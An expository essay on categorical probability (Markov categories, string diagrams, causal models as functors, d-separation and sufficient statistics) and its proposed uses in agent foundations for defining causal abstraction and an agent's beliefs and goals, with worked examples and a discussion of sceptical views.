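# Categorical probability and formal theories of abstraction and agency

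## Probability as diagrams, and what agent foundations wants from it

Categorical probability is a branch of mathematics that treats random processes as components that can be connected. Each process takes in some values and produces others, partly by chance. Two processes can run one after the other or side by side, and many properties of the combined system depend only on how the processes are connected, not on the particular probabilities inside each one. The subject applies category theory, the general mathematics of composition, to material from statistics, computer science and the study of causation. Some of its users work in agent foundations, a field that seeks exact definitions of agency, belief, goals and abstraction, mostly to help make artificial intelligence safe.

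Two questions from agent foundations connect the fields. One is when a coarse model counts as a faithful summary of a detailed one. For example, a physicist can describe a gas by the motions of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives this example alongside climate data, medical scans and economics. It also includes neural networks, where engineers have the full detailed model but still want a short description that a person can follow. A coarse model omits detail by design, so the hard part is defining how its predictions should still match those of the detailed model, above all predictions about what happens when someone intervenes.

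The other question is when a physical system has beliefs and goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a delivery drone to explain why the answer matters. A friendly goal does not make the drone safe if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Levine wants definitions precise enough for researchers to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or to establish that it has none. Behaviour alone cannot settle the question, because many pairings of a goal with a picture of the world lead to the same actions. Levine's thermostat example shows how weak the everyday notion of goals and beliefs is. If someone rewires a thermostat to switch on a cooling unit instead of the heating, every drop in temperature makes it call for more cooling, and the room keeps getting colder.

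Each of these questions involves a proposed map from a detailed system to a simpler description, such as from molecules to a temperature or from a machine's internal states to beliefs. The map must agree with how the system changes. A map to beliefs is called an interpretation map, and the beliefs it assigns must update consistently. Researchers disagree about which mathematics should express this requirement. The essay *Agent foundations* describes researchers in the field as "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". Categorical probability offers one set of candidates.

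### Channels and the drawings that join them

A channel gives each input a probability distribution over outputs. For finite sets X and Y, it is a table of nonnegative numbers f(y | x) in which the entries for each x add up to 1. It is also called a stochastic matrix or, when the sets may be infinite, a Markov kernel.

A rain sensor is a channel. Suppose that it reads "wet" with probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.2 when it does not. An alarm connected to the sensor is another channel: suppose it rings with probability 0.8 on a wet reading and 0.1 on a dry one. To find how the alarm responds to rain, one sums over the readings in between:

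(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x)

Here f is the sensor and g the alarm. In rain the alarm rings with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and in dry weather with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. The formula is ordinary matrix multiplication. Channels can also run side by side without affecting each other, and then their probabilities multiply: (f ⊗ g)(w, z | x, y) = f(w | x) g(z | y).

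A category is a collection of objects and processes between them, in which two processes compose whenever one ends at the object where the other begins. Grouping makes no difference, so h after (g after f) is the same as (h after g) after f. Every object also has an identity process that changes nothing. Finite sets with channels between them form a category. If processes can also run side by side and wires can cross, the category is called symmetric monoidal, and string diagrams work for categories of this kind.

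In a string diagram, each wire stands for a variable and each box for a process. Most authors in this field draw time running up the page, so the sensor and the alarm become two boxes on a single vertical line. A box with no wire entering from below is a process without input, which for channels means a probability distribution. The diagrams are exact notation with fixed rules for redrawing, and two diagrams denote the same process if the rules turn one into the other. Some algebraic laws then don't need to be stated. For example, the two groupings of h, g and f have the same diagram.

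### Copying, discarding and determinism

Probability needs two more pieces. Copying takes a value x and outputs the pair (x, x) with certainty. Discarding takes a value and outputs nothing. They obey the expected rules: swapping the two copies changes nothing, making a copy and discarding it has no effect, and duplicating either copy gives the same three copies.

*A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence* (Fritz, 2019) defines a Markov category as a symmetric monoidal category in which every object has copying and discarding maps that satisfy these rules and are compatible with side-by-side composition. The definition also requires that running any process and discarding its output be the same as discarding its input. For channels, this means that probabilities sum to 1, since discarding the output of f sums f(y | x) over all y. Discarding only some of the outputs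 gives a marginal distribution, which is the distribution of the variables that remain.

Copying has no such law. To see why, we can compare flipping a fair coin once and copying the result, written as 0 or 1, with making two separate flips.

| Outcome | Flip once, then copy | Flip twice |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The distributions differ, so copying after the flip is not the same as flipping for each copy. This difference defines randomness. A process f is deterministic when copying its output equals copying its input and running f on each copy, in symbols copy ∘ f = (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy. *Markov category*, an article on the online category theory reference nLab, gives the example of a process that adds a die roll to a number. The two results agree if the die is rolled once and the sum is copied, but they usually differ if the number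 is copied first and the die is rolled separately for each copy.

For a distribution p on a finite set, the equation holds only if p(x) = p(x)² for every x. Each probability must then be 0 or 1, so a single outcome has probability 1. The same calculation shows that the channels between finite sets that satisfy the definition are exactly the ordinary functions, as intended. The definition doesn't use numbers, so it also applies in settings without them.

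The coin also shows that a Markov category can represent correlations, which a category of plain functions cannot. In both columns of the table, discarding either result leaves a fair coin, so the two joint distributions differ only in how the results are related. According to nLab, a Markov category in which every process is deterministic has no such correlations, so once the input is known, no output gives any information about another. Inference, in the sense of learning about one variable by observing another, requires randomness.

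Markov categories do not require numerical probabilities. Fritz's second basic example keeps finite sets as objects but tracks only which outcomes are possible, an approach called possibilistic. A process assigns to each input a non-empty set of possible outputs, so it is a total relation. Its table contains 1 for possible and 0 for impossible, and composition uses the same sum as before, except that 1 + 1 = 1. A coin is the set {0, 1}. Flipping it and copying the result makes 00 and 11 possible, while flipping twice makes all four pairs possible, so the coin again fails the test for determinism. A proof that uses only the rules of Markov categories holds for both possibilities and probabilities.

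Many theorems need assumptions beyond the basic rules. A common one is that conditionals exist, meaning that any joint distribution p(x, y) splits into a distribution of x followed by a channel from x to y. In finite probability this is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and Bayes' rule is the special case that turns a channel around. Conditionals exist for finite sets, whether one tracks probabilities or possibilities, and for Gaussian variables. They can fail to exist in the category of all measurable spaces, the most general setting of standard probability theory. Each theorem is therefore stated with the axioms it needs, and a reader has to check that these hold before applying it.

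### Why a causal model is a functor

A causal model consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are variables, and one mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is a channel that produces the variable from its parents in the graph, the variables with arrows into it. The rain example has the graph rain → sensor → alarm and three mechanisms. Rain has no parents, so its mechanism is a distribution; let the probability of rain be 0.3. Multiplying the mechanisms gives the joint distribution:

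P(rain, sensor, alarm) = P(rain) P(sensor | rain) P(alarm | sensor)

The graph adds to this distribution an account of what happens under an intervention. Intervening on a variable X, written do(X), replaces its mechanism with a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Someone who sees a wet reading should use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.66, but someone who pours water on the sensor should leave it at 0.3, because pouring the water doesn't change the mechanism for rain. The alarm rings with probability 0.8 in both cases. Causal models are meant to distinguish observation from intervention, and a faithful coarse model must preserve that distinction.

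The categorical version separates the wiring of the model from its numbers. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, call these syntax and semantics. The syntax has one wire for each variable and one empty box for each mechanism, with the variable's parents as input wires and the variable as output. The free Markov category of the graph consists of all the diagrams that can be built from these boxes, with free use of copying, discarding and crossing wires. Two diagrams are equal only when the rules force them to be. One of these diagrams represents the joint distribution. In it, the rain wire splits into two copies, one to report and one to feed the sensor. Other diagrams represent parts of the system, or use the same mechanism twice, such as two sensors exposed to the same rain, although the original system has only one.

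A functor translates one category into another. It sends objects to objects and processes to processes, and the translation of a composite is the composite of the translations. Between Markov categories, it must also preserve side-by-side composition, copying and discarding. A functor from the free Markov category of the rain graph to the category of finite sets and channels assigns a finite set of values to each variable and a channel to each empty box. These assignments determine the whole functor, because every other diagram is a combination of those boxes and the functor must preserve combinations. Any choice of channels whose inputs and outputs match the assigned sets defines such a functor, because the free category contains no equations beyond the rules that all channels obey.

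A causal model on that graph consists of a set of values for each variable and a channel for each mechanism, so Lorenz and Tull can define it as such a functor without changing what the term covers. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) adopts nearly the same definition and credits Jacobs and colleagues with proving that these functors correspond to causal Bayesian networks, the standard form of causal model in statistics. Lorenz and Tull's earlier introduction, *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023), describes a class of string diagrams that match directed acyclic graphs one to one, so the drawings lose no information either.

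So far this is a change of notation. Its first practical effect is to let us keep the graph and change the target. Sending the same boxes to total relations gives a model of which combinations of values can occur. *Causal Theories*, Fong's 2013 master's thesis at Oxford, discusses deterministic, possibilistic and probabilistic models of a single causal structure in this way, and extends Bayesian networks beyond the finite sets that computer scientists usually assume.

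The last definition concerns two functors at once. Suppose F and G both translate the same category into another one. A natural transformation from F to G is a family of maps, one map α_A from F(A) to G(A) for each object A, such that for every process f from A to B,

α_B ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ α_A

Running F's version of the process and then converting the result gives the same answer as converting first and then running G's version. A commuting diagram is a picture of such an equation, with two routes from one corner to the opposite one.

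For example, suppose the detailed system is a counter that goes from 0 to 5, one step at a time, and then starts over. If the coarse description records only whether the number is even or odd, and the coarse step swaps the two, the condition holds, because stepping and then taking the parity always gives the same result as taking the parity and then swapping. The condition fails if the coarse description instead records whether the number is low (0, 1 or 2) or high (3, 4 or 5). Both 0 and 2 are low, but 0 steps to a low number and 2 steps to a high one, so no coarse step, even a random one, can be right about both. Each description keeps exactly one bit, but only parity is a faithful summary of this counter. Lorenz and Tull build their account of causal abstraction on natural transformations of this kind and require the conversion maps to be deterministic.

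### How the two fields met

Several researchers arrived at these ideas separately. According to nLab's history, William Lawvere described a category of Markov kernels in unpublished notes from 1962, and Nikolai Chentsov wrote about the same category in Russian in 1965. Probably neither knew of the other's work for decades. Peter Golubtsov introduced categories with copying and discarding into probability in 1999, calling them categories of "information transformers". Fong, apparently unaware of Golubtsov's work, used a similar structure for Bayesian networks. Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs set out the axioms in their present form in a 2019 paper, calling the structures "affine CD-categories", where CD stands for copy and discard. Fritz renamed them Markov categories and developed a large part of elementary statistics inside them.

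The link with AI safety became explicit in May 2021 at "Finding the Right Abstractions", an online summit that grew out of exchanges between the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the mathematical foundations of safe AI. David Spivak, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant organised the summit, which ran two mornings a week for three weeks, and the Long-Term Future Fund of the Centre for Effective Altruism funded it. John Wentworth presented abstraction as the information that remains relevant far away in a probabilistic model. Toby St Clere Smithe used Markov categories, among other tools, to ask what an action or a point of view is. Valeria de Paiva asked a more basic question in a talk abstract on the Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* page: "how do we know an abstraction is right?"

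The meeting was friendly but did not quite bring the two groups together. In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Hirsh recounts that a safety researcher would pose a problem, such as how to control an AI system, and a category theorist would reply by asking whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh, a category theorist, agreed with the other category theorists on the philosophy, but in most of the conversations heard no explicit attempt to go from questioning the safety researchers' concepts to supplying tools for their problems. The summary ends by proposing another summit to test whether any of the abstractions were good for the job.

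### What the framework promises, and what sceptics doubt

The promise most relevant to abstraction is a common language. Lorenz and Tull write that "there is currently no unified formalism for causal abstraction", and that researchers have not agreed on which of several closely related definitions suits which situation. They see a need for one when scientists have data at one level of detail and hypotheses at another, when engineers want to explain a neural network, and when a learning system has to find the right causal variables in raw data by itself. They argue that category theory fits because causal reasoning combines structure with probabilities, and abstraction relates one such combination to another. They also show that several existing definitions are special cases of theirs.

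Researchers who use functors to describe abstraction do not all define it the same way, though. Lorenz and Tull mention other papers that also treat abstraction between causal models as a natural transformation, but turn the models into functors differently and capture another notion of abstraction. Lorenz and Tull leave the relation between the two approaches to future work.

Fritz argues more broadly for using Markov categories throughout probability. Fritz compares ordinary measure theory, the textbook foundation, to programming in machine code, and Markov categories to a high-level language. Fritz lists four advantages and calls the first, a fresh understanding of familiar concepts, perhaps the least interesting. Another is generality, since a theorem proved from the axioms holds at once for finite, Gaussian and general probability, for stochastic processes, and for the possibilistic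 case wherever the axioms hold there. Proofs also become shorter and more visual. Finally, most results need only some of the axioms, so they still hold in settings where the other axioms fail. As evidence, Fritz proves abstract versions of three classical results on sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything in the data that bears on an unknown quantity. Fritz acknowledges that the approach moves some of the work elsewhere, because someone must first prove that measure-theoretic probability satisfies the axioms.

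Advocates of categorical probability disagree about how much the diagrams matter. In their 2023 introduction, Lorenz and Tull argue that causal reasoning is most natural and intuitive when done with diagrams. Fritz finds string diagrams convenient but does not consider them a central selling point, because he thinks the gain lies in generality and conceptual clarity, whatever the notation. If the main benefit is ease of reasoning, success means that people make fewer mistakes or see more quickly what a model implies, whereas generality is a benefit only if someone cares about the additional cases.

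Sceptics ask what one can do with a commuting diagram, and Erik Jenner's post *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* was a good occasion to ask. Jenner proposed treating an abstraction as a map that makes a diagram commute, so that letting the world evolve and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it and then running the model. The post generalises this idea from evolution in time to other tasks. Let F be a recipe that builds a new set from any set X, for instance the set of pairs of elements of X. An algebra is a map from F(X) to X, such as addition, which turns a pair of numbers into one number. A coalgebra is a map from X to F(X), and describes how a state unfolds. An abstraction is then a map f from X to a coarser set Y that respects the operation. For example, taking the last digit of whole numbers respects addition, since the last digits of two numbers determine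 the last digit of their sum. The choice of F specifies which task the summary has to support, which is a useful clarification because a summary can be faithful for one task and useless for another.

Jenner said the scheme's main attraction was that many examples fit it, and did not present it as the correct one. One reader accepted category theory as a good framework for thinking about such examples but added that "it is not clear to me that you can get anything actionable" out of the diagrams. Jenner also described the underlying idea as very far from new, and a commenter on the earlier post, *good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, said their 1991 paper had made exactly the same point. If people keep finding the same square of arrows, it is probably a sound condition to impose, but it is a weak one until somebody gives a way to find maps that satisfy it or to show that none exist.

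People have raised similar doubts about category theory in other applied fields. In *Category theory for data science*, the mathematician and consultant Cook (2019) was cautiously optimistic about its potential but "skeptical of most claims to have found useful applications". In *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, a post on a forum for category theorists, the student Pierre R (2025) passed on a professor's sharper question about whether category theory in AI merely describes constructions more briefly or proves results that would otherwise be out of reach or much harder. Nobody in the thread named such a result. James Deikun replied that AI has few theoretical results of any kind that apply to the systems people use, so the absence of categorical ones means little. John Baez, a prominent applied category theorist, answered that the usefulness of categories is "often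 less about theorems" and more about their place in a software environment, where the theorems mostly show that the software makes sense.

Baez's description fits where the funding has gone. When another forum user, Moby-Dick (2026), asked who applies category theory to AI alignment, Baez pointed to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British project that aims to let people specify exactly what an AI system should do and check that it does exactly that. Baez said that most people who work on both AI safety and category theory take part in it. A second reply named agent foundations as the longer-term strand.

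Levine's survey, dated 13 September 2026, gives an independent view of how far the categorical approach has spread. It invites mathematicians into AI safety through logic and game theory, probability and causality, algebra, and analysis and geometry, and it sets eight open problems. Neither its text nor its 80 references mention Markov categories, functors or string diagrams. This is some evidence that the approach has not spread far, because Levine began from summaries of about 100 AI safety papers and the section on probability takes up the same questions that categorical authors address. Levine asks what an agent's goals and beliefs are, and whether two models that make the same predictions must have internal variables that translate into one another. The section uses Bayesian networks, interventions, decision processes in which the agent sees only part of the world's state, and natural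 latents, which are variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and can be recovered from each part alone.

A researcher can therefore state both questions, and prove theorems about them, without category theory. But the categorical work also builds on these tools, since it redraws Bayesian networks and interventions rather than replacing them. Whether the redrawing is useful has to be judged one result at a time.

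### Four kinds of contribution

Such a comparison needs an older theory and a categorical version of it. The categorical version can relate to the older theory in four ways, and a single paper may contain more than one.

A restatement expresses the same content as an existing theory in different notation, so it covers no new cases. Defining a causal model as a functor into finite sets and channels, for example, restates the causal Bayesian network. A restatement can still be useful if it shortens a proof or makes an assumption easier to see.

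A generalisation makes the older result one case among several. Almost any argument in category theory also works in some wider class of categories, so a result should be called a generalisation only if at least one of the new cases is interesting in its own right. A result that adds only categories nobody uses is closer to a restatement. Fritz's theorems on sufficient statistics meet the standard because they cover Gaussian and general probability with a single argument.

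A correction fixes an error in the older theory or adds a missing condition. It requires pointing to the claim that fails, preferably with a counterexample. Showing that an old definition looks awkward in the new language is not enough.

A new result is a theorem, definition or method with no counterpart in the older theory. For agent foundations, a new result is stronger if it answers a question that someone could have asked without knowing any category theory, such as whether a given coarse model exists, how large its errors can grow, or whether a given machine can consistently count as holding beliefs. Fritz's paper settles a question from earlier work about Bayesian inversion, the operation that reverses a channel using Bayes' rule, but that question was already in categorical terms. The answer is new mathematics, though a statistician might never have felt the need for it.

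## Conditional independence read from a diagram

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither carries any information about the other. In the rain example, the weather and the alarm are related, because the alarm is more likely to ring in rain than in dry weather. But they are conditionally independent given the sensor, because the alarm responds only to the sensor. Someone who sees the sensor read "wet" learns nothing more about the alarm by looking outside.

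Statisticians write X ⊥ Y | Z for "X is independent of Y given Z". For finite variables, the textbook definition is that

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

for all x and y and for every z that can occur. Fritz defines the same idea by the shape of a diagram. A joint distribution displays X ⊥ Y | Z if the following procedure can produce it: draw z from some distribution φ, make three copies, output one of them, and feed the other two into separate channels f and g, which produce x and y. In symbols,

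P(x, y, z) = f(x | z) g(y | z) φ(z).

The definition requires only that some φ, f and g exist, but discarding outputs shows what they must be. Discarding x and y leaves only φ, so φ is the distribution of Z. Discarding only y shows that f is a conditional distribution of x given z, and the same argument works for g. For finite sets, the two definitions therefore agree. The diagram also makes sense where conditionals do not always exist, in settings that Cho and Jacobs's earlier categorical treatment excluded.

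Conditional independence also makes sense without probabilities. *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2022) gives a possibilistic example with three variables that take values in the same set. If the possible triples are exactly those with x = y = z, then X ⊥ Y | Z, because z determines both x and y. If instead z is constant and the only other constraint is x = y, the independence fails, because z does not determine x, and x still determines y.

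### Rules for deriving one independence from another

Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz studied rules that hold for conditional independence whatever the distribution. Four of them make up what they call a semigraphoid:

- Symmetry: X ⊥ Y | Z implies Y ⊥ X | Z.
- Decomposition: X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z implies X ⊥ Y | Z.
- Contraction: X ⊥ W | Z and X ⊥ Y | (Z, W) together imply X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z.
- Weak union: X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z implies X ⊥ Y | (Z, W).

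Contraction shows how a proof by redrawing works. The assumption X ⊥ Y | (Z, W) provides a diagram in which a source φ produces z and w, a box f makes x from copies of them, and a box g makes y from further copies:

P(x, y, z, w) = f(x | z, w) g(y | z, w) φ(z, w).

If we discard y, the box g disappears, and what remains is the joint distribution of x, z and w. The other assumption, X ⊥ W | Z, provides a second diagram for that same distribution, in which a source χ produces z and two separate boxes make x and w from it:

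f(x | z, w) φ(z, w) = h(x | z) k(w | z) χ(z).

The left side of this equation is still present in the first diagram, underneath g. We can therefore cut it out and put the right side in its place:

P(x, y, z, w) = h(x | z) · [k(w | z) g(y | z, w)] · χ(z).

The part in square brackets is a single channel that takes z and produces w and y. It is separate from the box h that produces x, so the diagram has the shape that defines X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. The proof uses no division by probabilities and no extra axioms, so contraction holds in every Markov category. Symmetry and decomposition also hold in every Markov category.

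Weak union is the only one of the four for which Fritz assumes that conditionals exist. Its starting diagram has one box that produces y and w together from z. To condition on w, we have to split that box so that w comes out first and y then depends on z and w, which conditionals allow.

A fifth rule, intersection, fails even in ordinary probability. It would let us conclude X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z from X ⊥ Y | (Z, W) and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y). For a counterexample, let X, Y and W be copies of one coin flip, and let Z be constant. Once W is known, Y adds no information about X, and vice versa, but Y and W together determine X. Intersection does hold when every combination of values has positive probability.

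### Pearl's criterion and the cutting test

These rules need some independences to start from, and a causal graph supplies them. By Pearl's criterion, d-separation, a set Z of known variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain A → M → B or a fork A ← M → B with M in Z. It also blocks a path that contains a collider A → M ← B if neither M nor any descendant of M is in Z.

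Colliders work the opposite way because learning about a common effect makes its causes dependent. The rain sensor can read "wet" because it is raining or because someone poured water on it. These causes are unrelated, but after a wet reading, learning that someone poured water makes rain less likely. Hearing the alarm has a similar effect, so the rule also covers a collider's descendants.

Fritz and Klingler replace the path rules with a test on the string diagram:

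1. Discard every output that is not in X, Y or Z, and erase any box whose outputs all go unused, repeating until no such box is left.
2. Cut out the wires in Z, with all their branches, but leave the boxes in place.
3. Check whether any piece of the diagram still connects X to Y.

In the rain example, cutting the sensor's wire separates the weather from the alarm. Adding the person with the water as a second cause gives the sensor's box two input wires. If nobody knows the reading or the alarm, the first step erases both boxes, which leaves the two causes in separate pieces. If someone knows the reading, the sensor's box stays, and cutting its output wire leaves both inputs attached to it, so the causes remain connected. Knowing only the alarm also keeps the sensor's box, because the alarm depends on it. The procedure therefore handles colliders and their descendants without a separate rule.

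The idea came from the physicist Rob Spekkens. Fritz had recorded it in 2019 as an observation about the definitions of conditional independence, and the later paper proves that the cutting test and Pearl's criterion always agree on a causal graph. For such graphs, the test restates Pearl's criterion. Lorenzin and Zanasi (2025) think the restatement is an improvement, and in *Bayesian Networks, Markov Networks, Moralisation, Triangulation* they use d-separation as their example of a traditional tool that is "more convoluted than necessary". The cutting test has less of an advantage over another traditional test, which also checks connectedness. That test removes irrelevant variables, draws a line between any two parents of the same child (moralisation), deletes Z and looks for a connection. The string diagram needs no moralisation, because the parents of a variable already enter the same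 box.

### What the theorem assumes and covers

The main theorem concerns which processes a diagram can describe. Fritz and Klingler take a Markov category with conditionals and a diagram in which every wire is an observed output and each kind of box appears at most once. For any process f with matching inputs and outputs, they prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- Some choice of channels for the boxes turns the diagram into f.
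- Whenever Z d-separates X from Y in the diagram, f displays X ⊥ Y | Z.
- In f, every output is independent of its non-descendants given the inputs of the box that produces it.

The proof uses conditionals to show that d-separation implies independence. It builds the diagram one box at a time, from causes to effects. If Z separates X from Y, each box touches either only X and Z or only Y and Z, so the proof can merge it into the part that produces x or the part that produces y. A conditional is needed when a box on the X side also produces one of the variables in Z, because the proof then has to generate that variable first and reconstruct x from it.

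The other two assumptions matter only for the converse, from independences back to the diagram, which can fail without them. A hidden common cause can impose inequalities on the observed distribution, as in Bell's theorem in physics, that no list of independences expresses. If the same box appears twice, say for two sensors of the same make, the two must have the same error rate, but no independence can guarantee this.

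The theorem covers finite and Gaussian variables, as well as variables in standard Borel spaces, which include real numbers and mixtures of discrete and continuous data. It does not cover arbitrary measurable spaces. The full paper credits earlier proofs of the continuous case, first for distributions with a density and then for standard Borel spaces in general, although the 2022 extended abstract describes this case as entirely new. The categorical version adds a single proof that covers all these cases and several new ones, including possibilistic models and processes with inputs. For ordinary functions of an input, X ⊥ Y | Z means that x can be computed from z alone.

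This is a generalisation in the sense that it covers an interesting new case, but it gives a weaker result for one of the paper's examples than for the others. A Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step, applies the same transition box at every step, which a string diagram can express and a graph cannot. Because the box repeats, only one direction of the theorem applies. D-separation implies independence, but the independences do not guarantee that one fixed transition box produced the data.

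### Sufficient statistics

Statisticians also use conditional independence when the first variable is an unknown parameter with no distribution. In Fritz's version, a statistical model is a channel p from a parameter θ to data x, and a statistic is a deterministic map s from the data to a summary v. The statistic is sufficient if some channel α, which does not depend on θ, generates new data from the summary so that two procedures give the same joint distribution for every θ. The first draws x and reports it with s(x). The second draws x, reduces it to v = s(x), and reports a sample from α(v) with v. In the second procedure, θ affects the reported data only through v, so cutting the v wire separates θ from the reported data.

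For three flips of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the number of heads is sufficient for θ. Given one head, α assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three possible sequences, whatever θ is.

The classical Fisher–Neyman theorem recognises sufficiency from a formula: s is sufficient exactly when the probabilities factor as p(x | θ) = g_θ(s(x)) h(x), where h does not involve θ. For three flips with k heads, the probability is θ^k (1 − θ)^(3−k), which depends on the data only through k, and h is 1. Fritz's theorem has two equations in place of the formula. A channel α shows that s is sufficient exactly when

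α ∘ s ∘ p = p, and s ∘ α = identity almost surely.

The first equation requires that summarising the data and then refilling them restore their distribution for every θ. The second requires that data refilled from a summary have that same summary, at least for summaries that can occur. The joint distribution of data and summary appears in neither equation, but the theorem recovers it from them.

This step needs an axiom that Fritz calls strict positivity. Roughly, if a process is deterministic overall but has a random intermediate result, that result must be independent of the final output given the input. In the theorem, the overall process takes v to refilled data and back to v. The axiom holds wherever conditionals exist, and also for all measurable spaces, where conditionals may not exist. Even the simpler version of the axiom, without "almost surely", fails if one allows negative probabilities,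 which otherwise satisfy the definition of a Markov category. Fritz derives the classical formula from the theorem for finite sets and leaves the general measure-theoretic formula to later work, so the result generalises the classical theorem in the cases it covers but does not yet prove it in full.

### A computer-checked version

A proof by redrawing is easy to follow but also easy to get subtly wrong. Sargsyan (2026) checked much of this material by computer in Cubical Agda, a programming language in which programs can serve as proofs. The work covers the four semigraphoid rules, a proof that finite distributions form a Markov category, and versions of do-calculus, Pearl's rules for interventions. Affeldt, Garrigue and Saikawa had earlier proved all five graphoid rules in the proof assistant Coq by calculating with the probabilities of individual values. Sargsyan instead works with equalities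 between whole distributions, and these proofs also run as programs that can compute an updated probability.

The results for weak union and d-separation are narrower than their names suggest. In the code for weak union, the channel ignores its input W, so the statement is just decomposition with an extra input. It doesn't cover updating on W, which is the hard part. For d-separation, Sargsyan proves that separation implies independence on every finite graph when the variables in Z are set by intervention. The version for observed variables, which is what statisticians usually mean by d-separation, covers only the chain, the fork and the collider.

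The most original finding concerns a law of mixtures. Let p·a + (1 − p)·b mean "a with probability p, otherwise b". The interchange law, which many formalisations take as an axiom, is

p(q·a + (1 − q)·c) + (1 − p)(q·b + (1 − q)·d) = q(p·a + (1 − p)·b) + (1 − q)(p·c + (1 − p)·d).

The standard law swaps the order of two random choices, such as whether it rains and whether a sensor reads wet. It assumes that a wet reading is equally likely in rain and in dry weather, so it covers only a sensor that doesn't respond to rain. A working sensor might read wet with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. If the probability of rain is 0.3, the outer weight after the swap is the overall probability of a wet reading, 0.41. The inner weights are the updated probabilities of rain, 0.66 after a wet reading and 0.05 after a dry one. Sargsyan shows that Bayesian updating needs a more general law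 that allows the inner weights to differ, and that the standard law is the special case in which they are equal. The general law was already known to hold for numerical probabilities, since both sides give each outcome the same total weight. The finding corrects a choice of axioms for proof assistants and doesn't change the theorems of statistics.

### Independences that the wiring hides

D-separation and the cutting test do not use the content of the boxes. They find the independences that hold for every choice of channels, but can miss one that holds because a particular box is deterministic.

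If Y is an exact copy of X in the chain X → Y → Z, and Z depends on Y with some noise, then Y is independent of Z given X. Knowing X already tells us Y, so learning Z adds no information about Y. The graph does not show this independence, because conditioning on X does not block the arrow from Y to Z. The cutting test does not show it either, since the box g that produces Z still connects Y to Z after we cut the X wire.

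We can redraw the string diagram to show that Y and Z are independent given X, because the box f that makes Y from X is deterministic. In the original diagram, f runs once and its output splits into two copies, one to report as Y and one to feed into g. By the definition of determinism, running f once and copying the output equals running f on two copies of the input, so we can move the copying step below f. X now splits three ways: one copy goes to the output, one goes through f to become Y, and one goes through a second f and then g to become Z. If we cut X in this diagram, Y and Z fall into separate pieces. Separation implies independence even in diagrams with repeated boxes and hidden wires, so Y ⊥ Z | X.

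Fritz also proves a more general fact that doesn't depend on finding the right way to redraw the diagram. If one output of a process is a deterministic function of the input, it is independent of all the other outputs given the input. The proof needs the simpler positivity axiom.

The original diagram also shows that X ⊥ Z | Y, because cutting Y separates X from Z. Sliding hides this independence, because X is still connected to Z through the second f in the new diagram. We therefore need both diagrams to show the two independences. d-separation always obeys the intersection rule, so any causal graph on the three variables that showed both would also imply Z ⊥ (X, Y), which is false because Z depends on Y. The theorems above also don't guarantee that every independence caused by determinism will appear in some redrawing.

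### Factored space models

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) start from this failure of causal graphs in *Factored Space Models*. Their theory comes from agent foundations and uses no category theory. They want to treat detailed and coarse descriptions together, and a coarse variable is typically a deterministic function of detailed ones. Their example has a list of numbers, their mean, and a third variable equal to the mean plus noise. These variables have the same pair of independences as the chain above. According to the paper, even D-separation (with a capital D), an older extension of Pearl's criterion to deterministic variables, fails on this example.

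A factored space is a finite set of possible worlds written as a product, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ. The theory covers distributions in which the factors are independent, so each factor is a separate source of randomness. A variable is any function on Ω. The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X.

Conditioning can link factors that were independent. If we learn that two independent coins match, for example, each determines the other. Given an event C, a set J of factors generates X if J determines X within C and C is the product of a condition on the factors in J and a condition on the rest. The conditional history H(X | C) is the smallest such set. When C is the event that the coins match, neither coin alone meets the second requirement, so each coin's conditional history contains both coins.

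X and Y are structurally independent given Z if H(X | z) and H(Y | z) have no factor in common for any value z. The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if X ⊥ Y | Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if the independence holds throughout some region of these distributions, however small, it holds in all of them. This is because the difference between the two sides of the independence equation is a polynomial, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere.

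For the copying chain, let one factor be X and another be the noise in Z. Given X = x, Y can take only one value, so no factor is needed to determine it and its history is empty. An empty history shares nothing with the history of Z, so Y ⊥ Z | X. The same model also gives X ⊥ Z | Y, because the history of X is likewise empty given Y = y.

The theorem also separates structural independence from coincidence. Let X and Y be independent coins, with both values of X possible, and let Z = X XOR Y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Write p for P(Y = 1). If X = 0, then Z equals Y, and if X = 1, then Z is the opposite of Y:

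P(Z = 1 | X = 0) = p, and P(Z = 1 | X = 1) = 1 − p.

The two are equal only at p = 1/2, so X and Z are independent only if Y is exactly fair. At p = 0.51 the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. The history of X is the first coin and the history of Z is both coins. They overlap, so X and Z are not structurally independent. The cutting test agrees, because X feeds the box that makes Z. (The paper's own version of the example biases X, but that would leave X and Z independent. The other coin has to be the unfair one.)

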